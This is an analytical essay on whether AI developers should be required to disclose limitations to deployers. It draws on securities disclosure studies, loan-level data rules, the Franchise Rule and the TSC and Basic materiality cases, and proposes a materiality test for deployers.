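Effects on third parties are probably a stronger reason for a mandate in AI than in securities. A rejected job applicant has no contract with the vendor and no say in which tool the employer buys. The employer may be satisfied with a tool that saves time and finds enough good candidates, even if it passes over 40 people with career gaps who deserved an interview. Unravelling cannot solve this problem, because it gives sellers no reason to disclose information that their buyers won't pay for.

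Voluntary disclosures may also be hard to compare. Even if every vendor disclosed something, one might report accuracy, another the hours its customers saved, and a third how often its tool agreed with human recruiters. No single vendor has much reason to design a common measure, since it would mostly help customers compare that vendor with its rivals. Easterbrook and Fischel, though doubtful about mandates, recognised that a company ignores the benefits its disclosures bring to other companies' investors, and that this could justify some standard requirements. Theory alone cannot show whether such benefits exceed the costs, so studies of what happened when securities disclosure became compulsory matter a great deal.

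### How much AI developers disclose now

The most detailed measurement is the Foundation Model Transparency Index ("foundation model" is another name for a general-purpose model). Its newest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 items, ranging from training data and water use to change logs and usage policies. Seven companies submitted reports on their own practices, and the researchers gathered information on the other six. The average score was just under 41. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney each scored 14.

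The average was 58 in 2024, but the researchers have since changed the items, the companies and how they collect information, so the fall does not measure a change in behaviour alone. Individual cases show clearer signs of decline. The developer AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025, although its overall score was among the highest.

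The 2024 edition also hints at why companies had been silent. When the researchers asked companies to submit reports, they disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 items each. If disclosure had been very burdensome, a request from academics would probably not have changed much. However, some of the answers were easy to give, such as a statement that the company did not use human labour to create training data.

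For *AI Transparency Atlas*, Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) checked which of 11 subjects were covered in each of 100 model cards from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. More than 90% included the model's architecture, evaluation metrics and computing requirements. About 65% had something on safety evaluation, and about 60% had something on bias and fairness. Many cards mentioned limitations, but few described them in depth.

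The cards were also hard to compare. They contained 947 different section names, including 97 for information about usage and 52 for evaluation. An employer comparing several models would first have to work out which sections correspond, and even sections with the same heading might not cover the same things.

Mamirov and colleagues then scored the public documentation of 50 models. Their software searched the web for information on each subject, and three language models voted on whether the coverage was detailed, superficial or absent. The scoring cost less than $3 in total. Documentation of hallucinations (false output that a model presents as fact) was worth up to 4 points per model, or 200 in all. The 50 models lost 124 of those points, as well as 148 out of 200 for documentation of deceptive behaviour and 116 out of 200 for child safety evaluations.

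xAI scored about 80% in this study but 14 out of 100 in the Transparency Index. Mamirov and colleagues gave 45% of the weight to critical risks and safety evaluations, while about a third of the Index's items concern the data, computing power and other resources used to build a model. The two studies also collected and judged the information differently. A developer can therefore look open or secretive depending on what the researchers count, so a general transparency score is a poor basis for deciding whether deployers get what they need.

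Neither scoring system has a separate item for known limitations, which Colorado's law requires developers to disclose. Both focus on public information, so they miss documents that developers give customers confidentially. The Index also doesn't measure voluntary disclosure alone, because the EU's documentation duties had just begun to apply. However, companies that had signed the Code of Practice scored only slightly higher than the others.

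### Whether unravelling can work for AI

Buyers have to be able to verify what developers tell them, at least after the purchase. Many claims about AI are harder to verify than the number of apples in a box. They are closer to another of Grossman's examples, a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer specialist in the world. Test results are more precise, but Wan and colleagues found that companies often described their methods too briefly for outsiders to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its test data, so customers cannot tell whether a high score reflects ability or questions the model had already seen. The résumé vendor's two percentages would be easier to verify, because an auditor with access to the test data could recalculate them.

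The developer must also know the quality of what it sells, and buyers must know that it knows. The résumé vendor knows how its tool performed on its own test applicants but not how it performs on a particular employer's applicants, and the developer of the underlying model probably knows neither. This is close to the situation Dye describes. A customer cannot safely treat silence as proof of a bad result, because "we never tested that" is a believable explanation.

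Developers also choose which tests to run, whereas the sellers in Dye's model are informed or uninformed by chance. A vendor that suspects a problem with career gaps could decide not to test for it. Colorado may encourage this by requiring developers to disclose only known limitations, since a vendor that runs the test would have to report a bad result.

It is less clear whether buyers penalise developers that don't disclose. The three highest scorers in the Index, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, sell mainly to businesses, which might mean that business customers demand better documentation. But these are only three companies, and Amazon, which Wan and colleagues also class as focused on businesses, was in the middle group with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Wan and colleagues suggest that large developers want to avoid very low scores but have little incentive to get high ones. For many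 of the subjects on which companies disclose least, the researchers do not expect market forces to improve disclosure.

Developers with mediocre scores can succeed commercially even if their customers pay attention to disclosure. An employer has little reason to penalise a developer for not disclosing its water use or how it organises its research teams, and it might accept poor documentation in exchange for a much better model. Large customers can also ask for what they need in private, but a small company buying on standard terms usually cannot. Voluntary disclosure is therefore least likely to help the deployers with the fewest resources to test a product themselves.

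The case for a mandate is strong for facts like the résumé vendor's two percentages. The vendor already has them, reporting them would cost little apart from lost sales, and the rejected applicants who would benefit cannot bargain for them. The case is weaker for detailed training methods, which rivals could copy and most employers could not use. If nobody has run a test, the law would have to require one, or at least make the developer write "not tested" beside the item so that the employer knows to ask.

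## What happened when securities disclosure became compulsory

Since the 1930s, American lawmakers and regulators have several times imposed disclosure duties on companies that previously had none. Economists treat these changes as natural experiments and compare the affected companies with similar ones that the new duty did not cover. They usually measure abnormal returns and liquidity. An abnormal return is a change in a share's price beyond what movements in the wider market would explain. Liquidity is how easily investors can trade a share at a fair price, and it tends to fall when they fear that the person they are trading with knows more than they do.

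### The dispute over the laws of 1933 and 1934

Congress believed that adequate information would have kept investors away from some $25 billion of worthless securities, according to *In Defense of a Federally Mandated Disclosure System*. The economist George Stigler challenged this belief in 1964 by comparing how new shares from the 1920s and new shares from around 1950 performed against the market. If disclosure had helped investors avoid bad companies, the later buyers should have done better. Stigler found little difference in average returns. Irwin Friend and Edward Herman disputed his figures the same year and read them as favourable to the SEC.

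Returns on new issues did become less spread out after the laws, so fewer buyers had extreme losses or gains. Leuz and Wysocki (2015), in their review *The Economics of Disclosure and Financial Reporting Regulation*, describe two readings of that result. Supporters of the laws argue that disclosure helped investors judge risky companies. Sceptics reply that risky companies stopped selling to the public and raised money privately, so the public market looked safer even though investors were no better informed. A disclosure rule for AI could create the same false appearance of safety if the worst products moved to places where the rule did not apply.

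George Benston (1973) studied companies on the New York Stock Exchange, many of which had published accounts voluntarily before a 1934 law made disclosure compulsory. He compared companies that had already disclosed their sales with those that the law forced to do so, and found little evidence that the second group became less risky relative to the first. But the law also bound the first group, which could no longer stop disclosing, and those companies had originally chosen to be open. The second group had generally published its profits before the law, so investors may not have learned much from the sales figures.

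In *Mandatory vs. contractual disclosure in securities markets*, Mahoney and Mei (2006) studied NYSE companies' first filings under the 1934 Act. Share prices and trading volumes moved unusually when these companies announced earnings, but not when they made the new filings. The exchange already required financial reports, and the items added by the Act mostly concerned managers' pay and who owned the company. Investors apparently did not find those items valuable. The result is weak evidence about companies that had previously disclosed nothing, and publishing managers' pay might restrain it over several years without moving the share price on the day of the filing.

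Daines and Jones (2012) found that liquidity rose for exchange-traded shares relative to shares traded elsewhere, which the laws did not yet cover. But Leuz and Wysocki point out that it often rose more for companies that had already disclosed a required item than for those disclosing it for the first time. Investors may have valued the assurance that companies already disclosing the item could not stop, or something other than the laws may have raised liquidity. The Great Depression makes every comparison from this period hard to interpret, and Leuz and Wysocki call the evidence inconclusive and, if anything, unfavourable to the laws.

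The NYSE companies of 1934 resemble the AI developers that already publish long system cards. Those developers' customers would probably learn little from a mandate to disclose much the same information.

### Extending the duties to smaller companies

Many smaller companies' shares trade "over the counter" (OTC), through dealers instead of on an exchange. In 1964 Congress extended the reporting duties to the larger of these companies. *Mandated Disclosure, Stock Returns, and the 1964 Securities Acts Amendments* (Michael Greenstone, Paul Oyer and Annette Vissing-Jorgensen, 2006) compared them with exchange-listed companies that already had to report, matched by size and by the ratio of accounting value to market value. From when the law was first proposed until it took effect, the most affected OTC companies earned abnormal returns of 11.5% to 22.1%. They gained about 3.5% more in the weeks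 around the news that they had begun to comply.

Greenstone and his co-authors suggest that disclosure made managers focus on shareholders' interests. In support, they found that the affected companies' operating performance improved relative to the others'. If so, disclosure changed how managers ran their companies, as well as telling outside investors more about them. But part of the gain in share prices may have been a transfer from insiders, who could no longer enrich themselves at other shareholders' expense. In that case, the companies' owners as a whole gained less than the increase in share prices.

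Battalio and colleagues (2011) doubted that the law had any effect on value. They found that most OTC companies were already sending certified accounts to shareholders because a dealers' association required it. They also compared how share prices reacted when OTC companies announced a move to the NYSE. If compulsory disclosure raised value, prices should have risen more before 1964, when the move meant accepting stricter disclosure, than afterward, when these companies already had to disclose. They found no significant difference. Leuz and Wysocki answer that the SEC may have enforced its rules more strictly than the association did, and they ask for evidence that does not rest on share prices.

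A later extension had a much more visible drawback. The OTC Bulletin Board electronically displayed dealers' prices for small companies, and until 1999 it included companies that filed nothing with the SEC. A new eligibility rule then required them to file or leave. Leuz and Wysocki report that over 2,600 companies, 76% of the market segment, ended up in the Pink Sheets, a less regulated market where shares were harder to trade. A law review article, *Smaller Public Companies Post Sarbanes-Oxley* (2005), describes the resulting departures from public ownership as probably expected, if not intended.

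Bushee and Leuz (2005), in *Economic Consequences of SEC Disclosure Regulation*, found that shares in companies that began filing to stay on the Bulletin Board became easier to trade. But their prices fell around the announcements of the rule, which suggests that investors expected compliance to cost these companies more than it was worth. Companies that had already been filing gained in price and liquidity, although the rule required nothing new of them. They may have benefited from sharing a market with fewer opaque companies. That conclusion depends on a comparison with small NASDAQ companies, which may have differed from Bulletin Board companies in other ways.

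The SEC imposed a similar requirement in the 2020s. Under amendments to Rule 15c2-11, dealers could publicly quote prices for an OTC company after September 2021 only if the company published current information about itself. Bartlett and Honigsberg, in *When Disclosure Pays* (2025), followed over 3,000 securities whose companies had not been doing so. The companies behind about 800 of them began to disclose in time. The rest, roughly three quarters, chose not to comply and lost their public quotes, a similar share to that in 1999.

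For the companies that did not disclose, the average number of dealers making a market fell from nearly six to fewer than three, and the share of their securities with both a buying and a selling price dropped from about 90% to under 15%. Shares in companies that chose to disclose became easier to trade and rose 19.5% relative to the market in three days. In the abstract of their working paper, Bartlett and Honigsberg give that figure for a narrower group, companies that disclosed bigger losses than in their previous report, but either way, investors rewarded companies that published bad news.

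The 19.5% can't be treated as the value of the information, because a company's share price before disclosure also reflected the danger that it would lose its public quotes. Much of the jump may have been investors' relief that this would not happen, and the companies that complied were probably the ones with the most to gain. Similarly, if a hospital may buy only documented software, vendors will profit from documenting their products even if nobody at the hospital reads the documentation.

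Comparisons across OTC markets fit the same pattern. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Twilight Zone* (2017) summarises a study in which markets with weaker disclosure requirements had lower liquidity and a higher risk of a crash. Weak companies tend to end up in lenient markets, though, so the requirements may not have caused all of the difference.

### What a review of the studies could establish

Leuz and Wysocki conclude that the capital-market evidence on these American mandates is "fairly mixed". Several studies find that shares became easier to trade or less volatile, but the effects on share prices vary by study and by law. Companies regularly respond to a mandate by avoiding it. Researchers have little evidence on whether one company's disclosure benefits others, although such benefits are one of the main justifications for a mandate. For most of these rules, nobody can reliably quantify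 the total costs and benefits.

Their review also covers Regulation Fair Disclosure, which since 2000 has forbidden companies to give important news to selected analysts and large investors before the public. The rule reduced the advantage of well-connected investors. But less information circulated about some companies, especially smaller ones and those in technology, partly because fewer analysts followed them. Requiring AI developers to give every customer whatever they give their largest one could have a similar drawback, because a developer might stop answering the largest customer's questions candidly.

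There is less evidence on loosening the rules. The JOBS Act of 2012 let companies with under $1 billion in annual revenue disclose less when they first sold shares to the public. Dambra, Field and Gustafson (2015), in *The JOBS Act and IPO Volume*, estimated that the Act led 21 more companies a year to go public, a 25% increase. The increase was greatest among companies such as drug developers, whose disclosures could help rivals. Chaplinsky, Hanley and Moon (2017), in *The JOBS Act and the Costs of Going Public*, found no fall in legal, accounting or underwriting fees, and a larger discount on the shares that eligible companies sold. Investors may have demanded the larger discount because they had less information. The SEC's 2026 proposal on half-yearly reporting has not yet produced measurable results.

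### Loan-by-loan data for professional buyers

Buyers of asset-backed securities resemble deployers more closely than ordinary shareholders do. A bank bundles thousands of loans and sells claims on the repayments, and the buyer has to judge a complicated product whose parts it did not make. Before the 2008 financial crisis, buyers often received only averages for the whole bundle.

The European Central Bank (ECB) lends cheaply to banks that pledge such securities as collateral. From January 2013 it accepted the securities only with quarterly data about every loan behind them. For loans to small and medium-sized businesses, the template had 48 compulsory fields and 65 optional ones. A bank that left a field empty had to enter a code for the reason, such as never having collected the information. A central data warehouse checked the submissions for gaps and inconsistencies and made them available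 to investors, regulators and rating agencies.

*Enhancing Loan Quality through Transparency* (Ertan, Loumioti and Wittenberg-Moerman, 2017) studied 974,717 such loans from 37 banks in seven countries. It compared loans that a bank made after it started reporting with earlier loans in the same bundle, controlling for interest rate, collateral, remaining term and other features. In the whole sample, 7% of loans defaulted. Loans made under the reporting rule were about 2 percentage points less likely to default, and their borrowers fell behind by smaller amounts and for fewer days.

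The newer loans had had less time to go wrong, but the result held when Ertan and colleagues took account of a loan's age. It also held when they compared loans from the same months of 2013 at banks that had started reporting and banks that had not. The banks might still have bundled their better loans and kept the worse ones. That should have made the banks themselves riskier, but the cost of insuring against their default fell. This check is less convincing than the others because the euro crisis was easing at the time.

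Ertan and colleagues found larger improvements at banks that filled in more of the template, which suggests that collecting the data helped loan officers make better decisions. Improvements were also larger where other banks had reported many comparable loans, to businesses in the same industry and area. Standard fields, which today's model cards lack, make such comparisons possible.

But ordinary buyers may have played only a small part. European banks kept about 90% of their new securities of this kind after the crisis, largely to use as collateral at the ECB. The pressure came from the ECB, one very large counterparty that could refuse to lend. A national health service could put similar pressure on AI vendors by refusing undocumented products, but a small clinic could not.

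Since November 2016, the US SEC has required data on each underlying loan in publicly registered securities backed by car loans. The summaries used before then could hide risk layering, where one loan carries several risks. Suppose two bundles each contain 100 loans, including 20 to people with poor credit records and 20 that are large relative to the car's value. In one bundle these are the same 20 loans, which are very likely to default, and in the other they are 40 different loans, but the two summaries are identical. Similarly, a résumé tool's results for older applicants and for applicants with career gaps could both look tolerable even if older applicants with gaps did very badly.

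Neilson, Ryan and colleagues (2021), in *Asset-Level Transparency and the (E)valuation of Asset-Backed Securities*, compared car-loan securities with types the rule did not cover, such as those backed by credit cards. After the rule, the interest rates investors demanded became better predictors of later defaults, mainly for securities with more risk layering or a more complex structure. Credit ratings also became better predictors. The rating agencies could already obtain detailed data, so they may have become more careful because investors could now check their work. Neilson and colleagues estimate from download records that between 52% and 85% of prospective investors opened the loan data before the sale.

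The loans themselves did not improve. Average defaults rose by 72% for the car-loan securities, against 24% for the comparison group. The difference was no longer statistically significant once Neilson and colleagues controlled for the features of each deal, but they could not explain the rise, and some other shock to car loans may have affected their results.

The contrast with Europe may exist because some European banks had to gather information they had not been using, while American car lenders may mostly have published what they already had. If so, a rule like Colorado's, which covers only known limitations, would help deployers choose between products but do less to improve them. The EU's requirement to report tested accuracy would do more to improve products, because a vendor without a result would have to run a test.

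Loan data did not remove lenders' information advantage over investors or benefit every seller. In *Post-crisis Signals in Securitization*, Klee and Shin (2020) found that car lenders still knew more about their loans than investors did in the years after the crisis. The lenders kept their better loans longer before selling them, and investors paid more for loans with that history. In *Loan-Level Disclosure and the Convenience Yield of Asset-Backed Securities*, Schmidt and Zhang (2024) studied the safest securities, for which investors pay extra because they can use them almost like cash. According to Neilson and colleagues, an earlier version of that paper found that the disclosures reduced this premium. Their own study, however, found that the disclosures lowered sellers' borrowing costs overall.

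Issuers of registered mortgage securities must disclose up to 270 data points, according to National Law Review's *SEC Requests Comment on RMBS and Harmonization of the "Asset-Backed Security" Definition* (2025). Private issuers have registered none of these securities since the SEC adopted the requirement in 2014, so the mandate seems at first to have destroyed this market. SEC commissioner Mark Uyeda took this as a strong sign that the approach "does not work", in a statement quoted in FindKnowDo's *SEC Seeks Feedback on Expanding Access to RMBS Markets*. The SEC (2025) asked for comments in September on whether to change the requirement.

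But the last registered offering was in June 2013, more than a year before the SEC adopted the rule, as the industry's own Structured Finance Association (2025) acknowledges. The rule therefore cannot easily explain why issuers stopped registering offerings, although it may have kept them from resuming. Issuers also kept selling without registering. Free Writings' *Concept Release on RMBS Disclosures and Enhancements to ABS Registration* (2025) notes that all private offerings since then have used exemptions from registration.

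### The Franchise Rule

A person who buys a fast-food franchise pays for a complete business system, often with most of their savings, and signs a contract that is hard to leave. Since 1979, the FTC's Franchise Rule has required the seller to provide a disclosure document first, and the current version requires this at least 14 days before the buyer signs or pays. The document's 23 items include lawsuits, fees, the estimated initial investment and audited accounts. It must also show how many outlets opened, closed or changed hands in the past three years, and give contact details for current franchisees and those who left in the last year.

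A small employer choosing a résumé tool is more like this buyer than like a fund manager. The employer and the buyer both lack analysts to consult and a market price to rely on, and they can't learn much about the product without using it. The list of former franchisees is particularly useful because it lets a buyer check the seller's account with people who have no reason to flatter the product. A similar rule could require AI vendors to name customers that stopped using their tools, if those customers agreed.

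The Franchise Rule does not require sellers to disclose how much money existing outlets make, which is probably the figure buyers want most. A seller that leaves it out must state that it makes no claim about earnings. Any figures a seller does give must have a reasonable basis.

There is no good measurement of whether the rule works. It applied nationwide from the start, which left no unaffected buyers for comparison, and most franchisees' profits are private. In *Enforcement of the Franchise Rule* (2001), the General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found no reliable data on how often franchisees and sellers had problems with each other. AI legislators could therefore borrow a tested format from the rule, but they would lack evidence of its effects.

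### Which results have a counterpart in AI procurement

| Outcome in the studies | What it measures | Nearest counterpart for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Abnormal return | How investors revalue the company that discloses | Change in a product's sales or price, which outsiders rarely see |
| Liquidity | How costly it is to trade with someone who may know more | Time and money that a deployer spends on trials and questions before buying |
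| Exit | Companies leaving the regulated market | Developers withdrawing a product from a use or a place |
| Interest rates predicting defaults | How well buyers judge risk in advance | How well a deployer can predict a tool's errors on its own cases |
| Loan defaults | Quality of what the discloser sells | Error rates, and gaps between groups, in products released after the rule |

The securities literature has focused mainly on share prices because they are public and change by the minute, but they are the least useful guide here. A hospital does not benefit when its software supplier's shares rise, and an honest statement of the software's limitations could lower those shares while helping the hospital. The last two outcomes in the table are more relevant because they concern the buyer's judgement and the product.

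Researchers could measure them in Colorado by testing the same kinds of hiring tool before and after the state's law takes effect in January. They would have to run the first tests this month, or use old versions of the tools that vendors had kept.

### Whether small AI developers would leave

Documentation costs do not shrink in proportion to a company's sales. If preparing and updating the documents cost $60,000 a year, that would be 0.3% of sales for a vendor with sales of $20 million, but 15% for one with sales of $400,000. This kind of burden drove small companies off the Bulletin Board, so legislators should expect some small AI vendors to leave the market or never enter it.

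The 76% figure is still a poor forecast. Companies that left the Bulletin Board lost convenient trading in their shares but could keep selling their products. A vendor that makes only hiring software would lose its Colorado customers if it withdrew. SEC reporting also costs more, since it includes annual audited accounts, whereas Colorado requires a developer to write down limitations it already knows and to report material changes. The EU's high-risk rules require more work than Colorado's, and a small vendor might reasonably decide to stay out of Europe.

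Applicants are better off if a vendor withdraws because no employer would buy its tool after reading the test results. But the same rule could drive out a good product whose maker cannot afford the paperwork, and counting withdrawals would not show which had happened.

Employers might also replace a small vendor's tool with a less documented one, much as some stocks moved to the Pink Sheets. A recruiter could paste résumés into a general chatbot that Colorado's law exempts and ask it to rank them. The chatbot's developer would not have to tell the employer how the tool treats career gaps.

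Labels are a milder alternative to exclusion. In 2007 OTC Markets Group assigned every Pink Sheets company to a disclosure tier and marked the tiers on its websites. *Private Intermediary Innovation and Market Liquidity*, by Jiang, Petroni and Wang, examines this change. A regulator could similarly let very small AI vendors sell undocumented tools for a limited period if the employer saw a plain warning before signing, though the warning would protect the employer more than the job applicants.

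## Choosing what must be disclosed

The vendor of a résumé tool could give an employer thousands of facts about it, most of which would not affect anything the employer does. Securities lawyers have the same problem with companies, and they use the test of materiality to decide which facts matter. A rule for AI can borrow the test, but its drafters have to base it on the decisions of deployers, such as the employer, instead of those of investors.

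### The Supreme Court's test

The modern definition of a material fact comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *TSC Industries, Inc. v. Northway, Inc.* (1976). In 1969 TSC asked its shareholders to approve selling its assets to National Industries, which already owned 34% of TSC. Northway, a shareholder, sued because the document sent to shareholders before the vote left out several facts, including that National's president was also the chairman of TSC's board.

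A lower court had ruled that a fact is material if a reasonable shareholder "might" consider it important. The Supreme Court found this too broad and required a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider the fact important in deciding how to vote. A plaintiff must show that the fact would have significantly altered the "total mix" of available information, but not that it would have changed the vote. The Court worried that under a lower standard, managers afraid of lawsuits would "bury the shareholders in an avalanche of trivial information".

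Voters in this case already knew that National had chosen five of TSC's ten directors. Because that fact was part of the total mix of information, the Court would not declare the chairman's identity obviously material and left the question for trial. Similarly, an employer that already has a tool's results for applicants with career gaps would learn little from a warning that averages can hide differences between groups.

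Many limitations are risks that may never cause harm. In *Basic Inc. v. Levinson* (1988), the Court considered when an uncertain event is material. The manufacturer Basic denied three times in 1977 and 1978 that it was discussing a merger, then accepted an offer of $46 a share. Shareholders who had sold in the meantime sued. Basic argued that merger talks are immaterial until the two sides agree on price and structure. The Court refused to draw a fixed line and held that materiality depends on both the probability of the event and its magnitude "in light of the totality of the company activity".

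### One risk, two companies

The Court spoke of balancing, but multiplying probability by magnitude gives a useful first estimate. Suppose that the résumé tool's treatment of career gaps creates a 5% chance of a $2 million discrimination claim:

0.05 × $2,000,000 = $100,000.

An expected cost of $100,000 is 10% of the annual profit of an employer that earns $1 million, but 0.01% of the profit of a vendor that earns $1 billion. The employer would want to know about the risk, while the vendor's investors could reasonably ignore it. The expected cost understates the difference, because an actual claim would take two years of the employer's profit and might close the business.

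If the vendor has 500 such customers and has promised to pay their claims, its expected cost is $50 million, or 5% of its profit, which investors might well consider important. If its contracts leave the claims with the employers, most of that cost does not appear in the vendor's accounts. Whether the tool's weakness is material to investors can therefore depend on a contract clause that changes nothing about the tool.

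Neither calculation includes the roughly 40 applicants a year whom the tool passes over at one employer, unless some of them sue.

### What companies disclosed about AI incidents

Under this standard, known as financial materiality, a company discloses harm to other people only if the harm could cost the company enough to matter to investors. Supporters expect companies to disclose serious harms in their filings eventually, because victims sue, regulators impose fines and customers leave. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) examined whether this happens with AI.

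Researchers collected 9,001 incidents from 2016 to September 2026 in which an AI system contributed to harm, and 18,229 SEC filings by 328 companies that had supplied or used such systems. They used language models to sort the incidents and the AI passages in the filings into the same 24 types of risk, such as discrimination and security vulnerabilities. For each incident, they checked whether the company's risk factors already covered that type of risk when the harm began, and whether its next regular report did. They also looked for current reports about the incident itself.

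Most incidents involved no company that files with the SEC, and others lacked a filing from before or after the incident. Excluding these left 1,901 incidents. In 950 of them, or half, the company never disclosed the type of risk involved. It disclosed the type both before and after the incident in 845 cases, only afterwards in 99, and only beforehand in seven.

Two incidents involving Alphabet, Google's parent company, illustrate the method. In November 2024, its Gemini chatbot told a student to die. Alphabet had already listed harmful AI content as a risk in its filings. In the same month, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%. Alphabet listed no matching risk in its filings before or after the changes.

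Companies disclosed the type of risk for 67% of the 796 system failures (such as errors and attacks on AI systems) but for only 2% of the 169 social harms (such as disinformation, damage to the news media and concentration of power). For 245 of the 383 disclosed incidents involving the safety, failures and limitations of AI systems, the matching passages named no victim other than the company.

Disclosure has expanded quickly, though not for social harms:

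| Kind of incident | Share whose risk type the company never disclosed, earlier | Same share, later |
|---|---|---|
| All matched incidents | 68% (2022) | 26% (first half of 2026) |
| System failures | 61% (2016–19) | 19% (2024–26) |
| Discrimination, toxic content, privacy, unsafe use and employment | 76% (before 2024) | 30% (since 2024) |
| Social harms | 99% (before 2024) | 96% (since 2024) |

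Most of the improvement followed the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, and companies' own incidents seem to have contributed little. Allmendinger and colleagues counted 972 occasions on which a company began to disclose a type of risk, and only 6% came within a year of an incident of that type at the same company. A customer therefore cannot infer from a new warning that the company's product has gone wrong.

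After a risk materialised, companies often edited their warning about it but rarely made it more specific. Of the 845 incidents with disclosure before and after, companies left the relevant passage unchanged in 45% and made edits that added nothing about the risk in 44%. In another 8%, they added information about the risk in general. Only 23 incidents, 1% of all 1,901, led to a revision that referred to the product, technology or harm involved. Companies reported the incident itself in 33 cases, fewer than 2% of the total.

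Allmendinger and colleagues tested whether chance could explain the gap between system failures and social harms, since a company with a long list of risks will match more incidents of every kind. They shuffled the risk types among each company's incidents within each year, 1,000 times. By chance alone, the earlier filings would have matched 54% of system failures and 29% of social harms, but they actually matched 62% and 1%. The gap also appeared within the 13 companies that had both kinds of incident. Dating incidents differently, or adding the suppliers of components such as general-purpose models, made little difference.

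The 2% figure depends more on the number of risk categories. With seven broad categories instead of 24, the share of social harms that companies never disclosed falls from 98% to 58%. For example, a warning about inaccurate chatbot answers then counts as a warning about damage to the information ecosystem. The share for system failures stays at 33%, so a much smaller gap remains.

A match is also a poor measure of a warning's quality. Two language models checked 94 incidents that the company had disclosed before and after. Each classified the matching passage as describing the right kind of harm in 89 cases, but nearly half of those passages were general sentences about the company's AI. The 50% coverage is therefore closer to an upper limit on useful disclosure than an estimate of it.

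The study has other limits. Incident databases rely on news coverage, which favours large companies in English-speaking countries. Five companies account for 76% of the matched incidents. OpenAI, which files nothing with the SEC, is linked to more incidents than any listed company except Alphabet. The language models could also have misread incidents or filings, although they agreed closely with a human on samples of 100 incidents and 100 passages.

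The most important limitation is that the researchers observed disclosures but not costs, so they cannot tell whether a company left out a harm because it cost almost nothing or because the company preferred not to mention it. An omission also does not show that a company broke the law. Amazon's filings had covered the relevant risk before only 8 of its 150 incidents, perhaps because a single incident is too small to matter to a company of that size.

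### Financial and double materiality

Under double materiality, a company must disclose financially material risks and also serious harm to other people, even if the harm never costs the company anything. Lawyers call the second part impact materiality.

The EU uses double materiality for reports on companies' social and environmental effects, but it has been reducing the reporting burden. Only companies with more than 1,000 employees and over €450 million in turnover now have to report, according to ACTMedia's *Fewer Companies Must Report Under CSRD, but ESG Data Isn’t Going Away* (2026). The Commission has also adopted revised reporting standards (EUbusiness' *Revised sustainability reporting standards to reduce red tape for EU businesses* (2026)). These are simpler but still based on double materiality, as the industry group Cascale explains in *What the Revised ESRS Mean for Double Materiality*.

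American regulators are moving the other way. SEC chairman Paul Atkins (2026), in *Statement by Chair Atkins on Reforming Regulation S-K*, cited the Supreme Court's warning about burying shareholders in trivial information to argue for cutting immaterial items. In November the SEC (2026) proposed new rules on executive pay that would give companies more freedom to decide what matters, removing a list of 15 example topics and raising the reporting threshold for executives' perks from $10,000 to $150,000.

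Supporters of financial materiality argue that a single purpose keeps filings focused. Investors know what they want from the document, and courts have a standard to apply, whereas "harm to others" has no obvious limit. Supporters add that other laws can protect other people. Opponents argue that many victims cannot impose a cost on the company. A newspaper that loses readers to an algorithm change may have no legal claim, and damage to public debate has no single victim who could sue.

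Allmendinger and colleagues read their results as evidence for double materiality. They also suggest that public authorities could instead use fines to make harms expensive enough for financial materiality to cover them. Either remedy could work for social harms, but their data cannot show which would work better.

The dispute is easier to resolve for a rule that protects deployers' decisions. A reasonable employer would want to know if its tool treats some applicants unfairly, whether or not they are likely to sue, and it also has legal duties to them. The test should therefore include harm to the people the deployer makes decisions about. The employer can do very little about AI's effect on elections or the news media, so those harms belong in public reports such as the risk statement that Chakravorti proposes.

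### A test for deployers

A drafter could adapt the Supreme Court's definition like this:

A fact about an AI system is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable deployer of the kind the developer supplies would consider it important in deciding whether to use the system, how to use or supervise it, or when to stop using it. Importance depends on the probability and size of the consequences for the deployer and the people affected by its use of the system, not on the size of the developer's business.

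The phrase "of the kind the developer supplies" matters because deployers differ. A large bank can run its own tests and may need only the technical details, but a small clinic may need to be told plainly that the software is unsuitable for children. A developer that sells to clinics should therefore write its disclosures so that their staff can understand them.

The three decisions extend the test beyond the purchase. An investor who dislikes a new disclosure can usually sell the shares the same day. A hospital may be unable to switch because it has a three-year contract and staff who depend on the software, but it can still benefit from facts that help it use a flawed product more safely.

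If materiality were the only test, the developer would judge which of its own weaknesses a customer would care about, and the resulting documents would be hard to compare. A short list of compulsory items could reduce both problems, with the developer still required to disclose anything else that is material. The developer would have to fill in every item or write "not tested" or "not applicable", much as banks had to explain empty fields in the European loan templates.

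A fixed core of required disclosures would be too broad for some products and too narrow for others, which is the objection the Court made in *Basic* to fixed rules about materiality. But *Basic* concerned whether statements about a merger were misleading, and judges could examine the facts afterwards. A vendor preparing a document for 500 customers needs to know beforehand what to put in it.

### Applying the test to particular facts

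The core disclosures should include performance by subgroup and setting. The employer can't tell from the résumé tool's average shortlisting rate how the tool treats applicants with career gaps, and a hospital needs results from patients and equipment like its own. No vendor can report on every subgroup, but a workable rule would name a few that every vendor in a field must test and require vendors to disclose any other large differences they have found.

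The vendor should also report how many cases it tested. A standard estimate of the 95% margin of error for a rate p measured on n applicants is:

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

If the vendor tested 50 applicants with career gaps and shortlisted 30%, the margin of error is about 13 percentage points, so the true rate could plausibly be from 17% to 43%, which includes the overall rate of 40%. With 1,000 applicants the margin is about 3 points, so the employer can be fairly confident that the shortfall is real.

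Frequency alone is a poor guide to which known failures must be disclosed. Suppose a hospital's software analyses 50,000 scans a year. A fault that misses a deadly condition in one scan out of 10,000 would affect five patients, and the hospital would want to know. A fault that misaligns the text in one report out of 20 would affect 2,500 reports but might not matter to anyone. A useful description of a failure covers how often it happens, when, and with what consequences.

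Conditions of use are material if the test results depend on them. If a vendor measured its hiring tool's accuracy while trained recruiters reviewed every shortlist, an employer whose managers accept the ranking without review would get different results. Chakravorti proposes that developers report who checks the AI and whether those people have the time, records and authority to overrule it. A developer can describe the checking done in its tests, but it doesn't know how the deployer's staff check the tool in practice.

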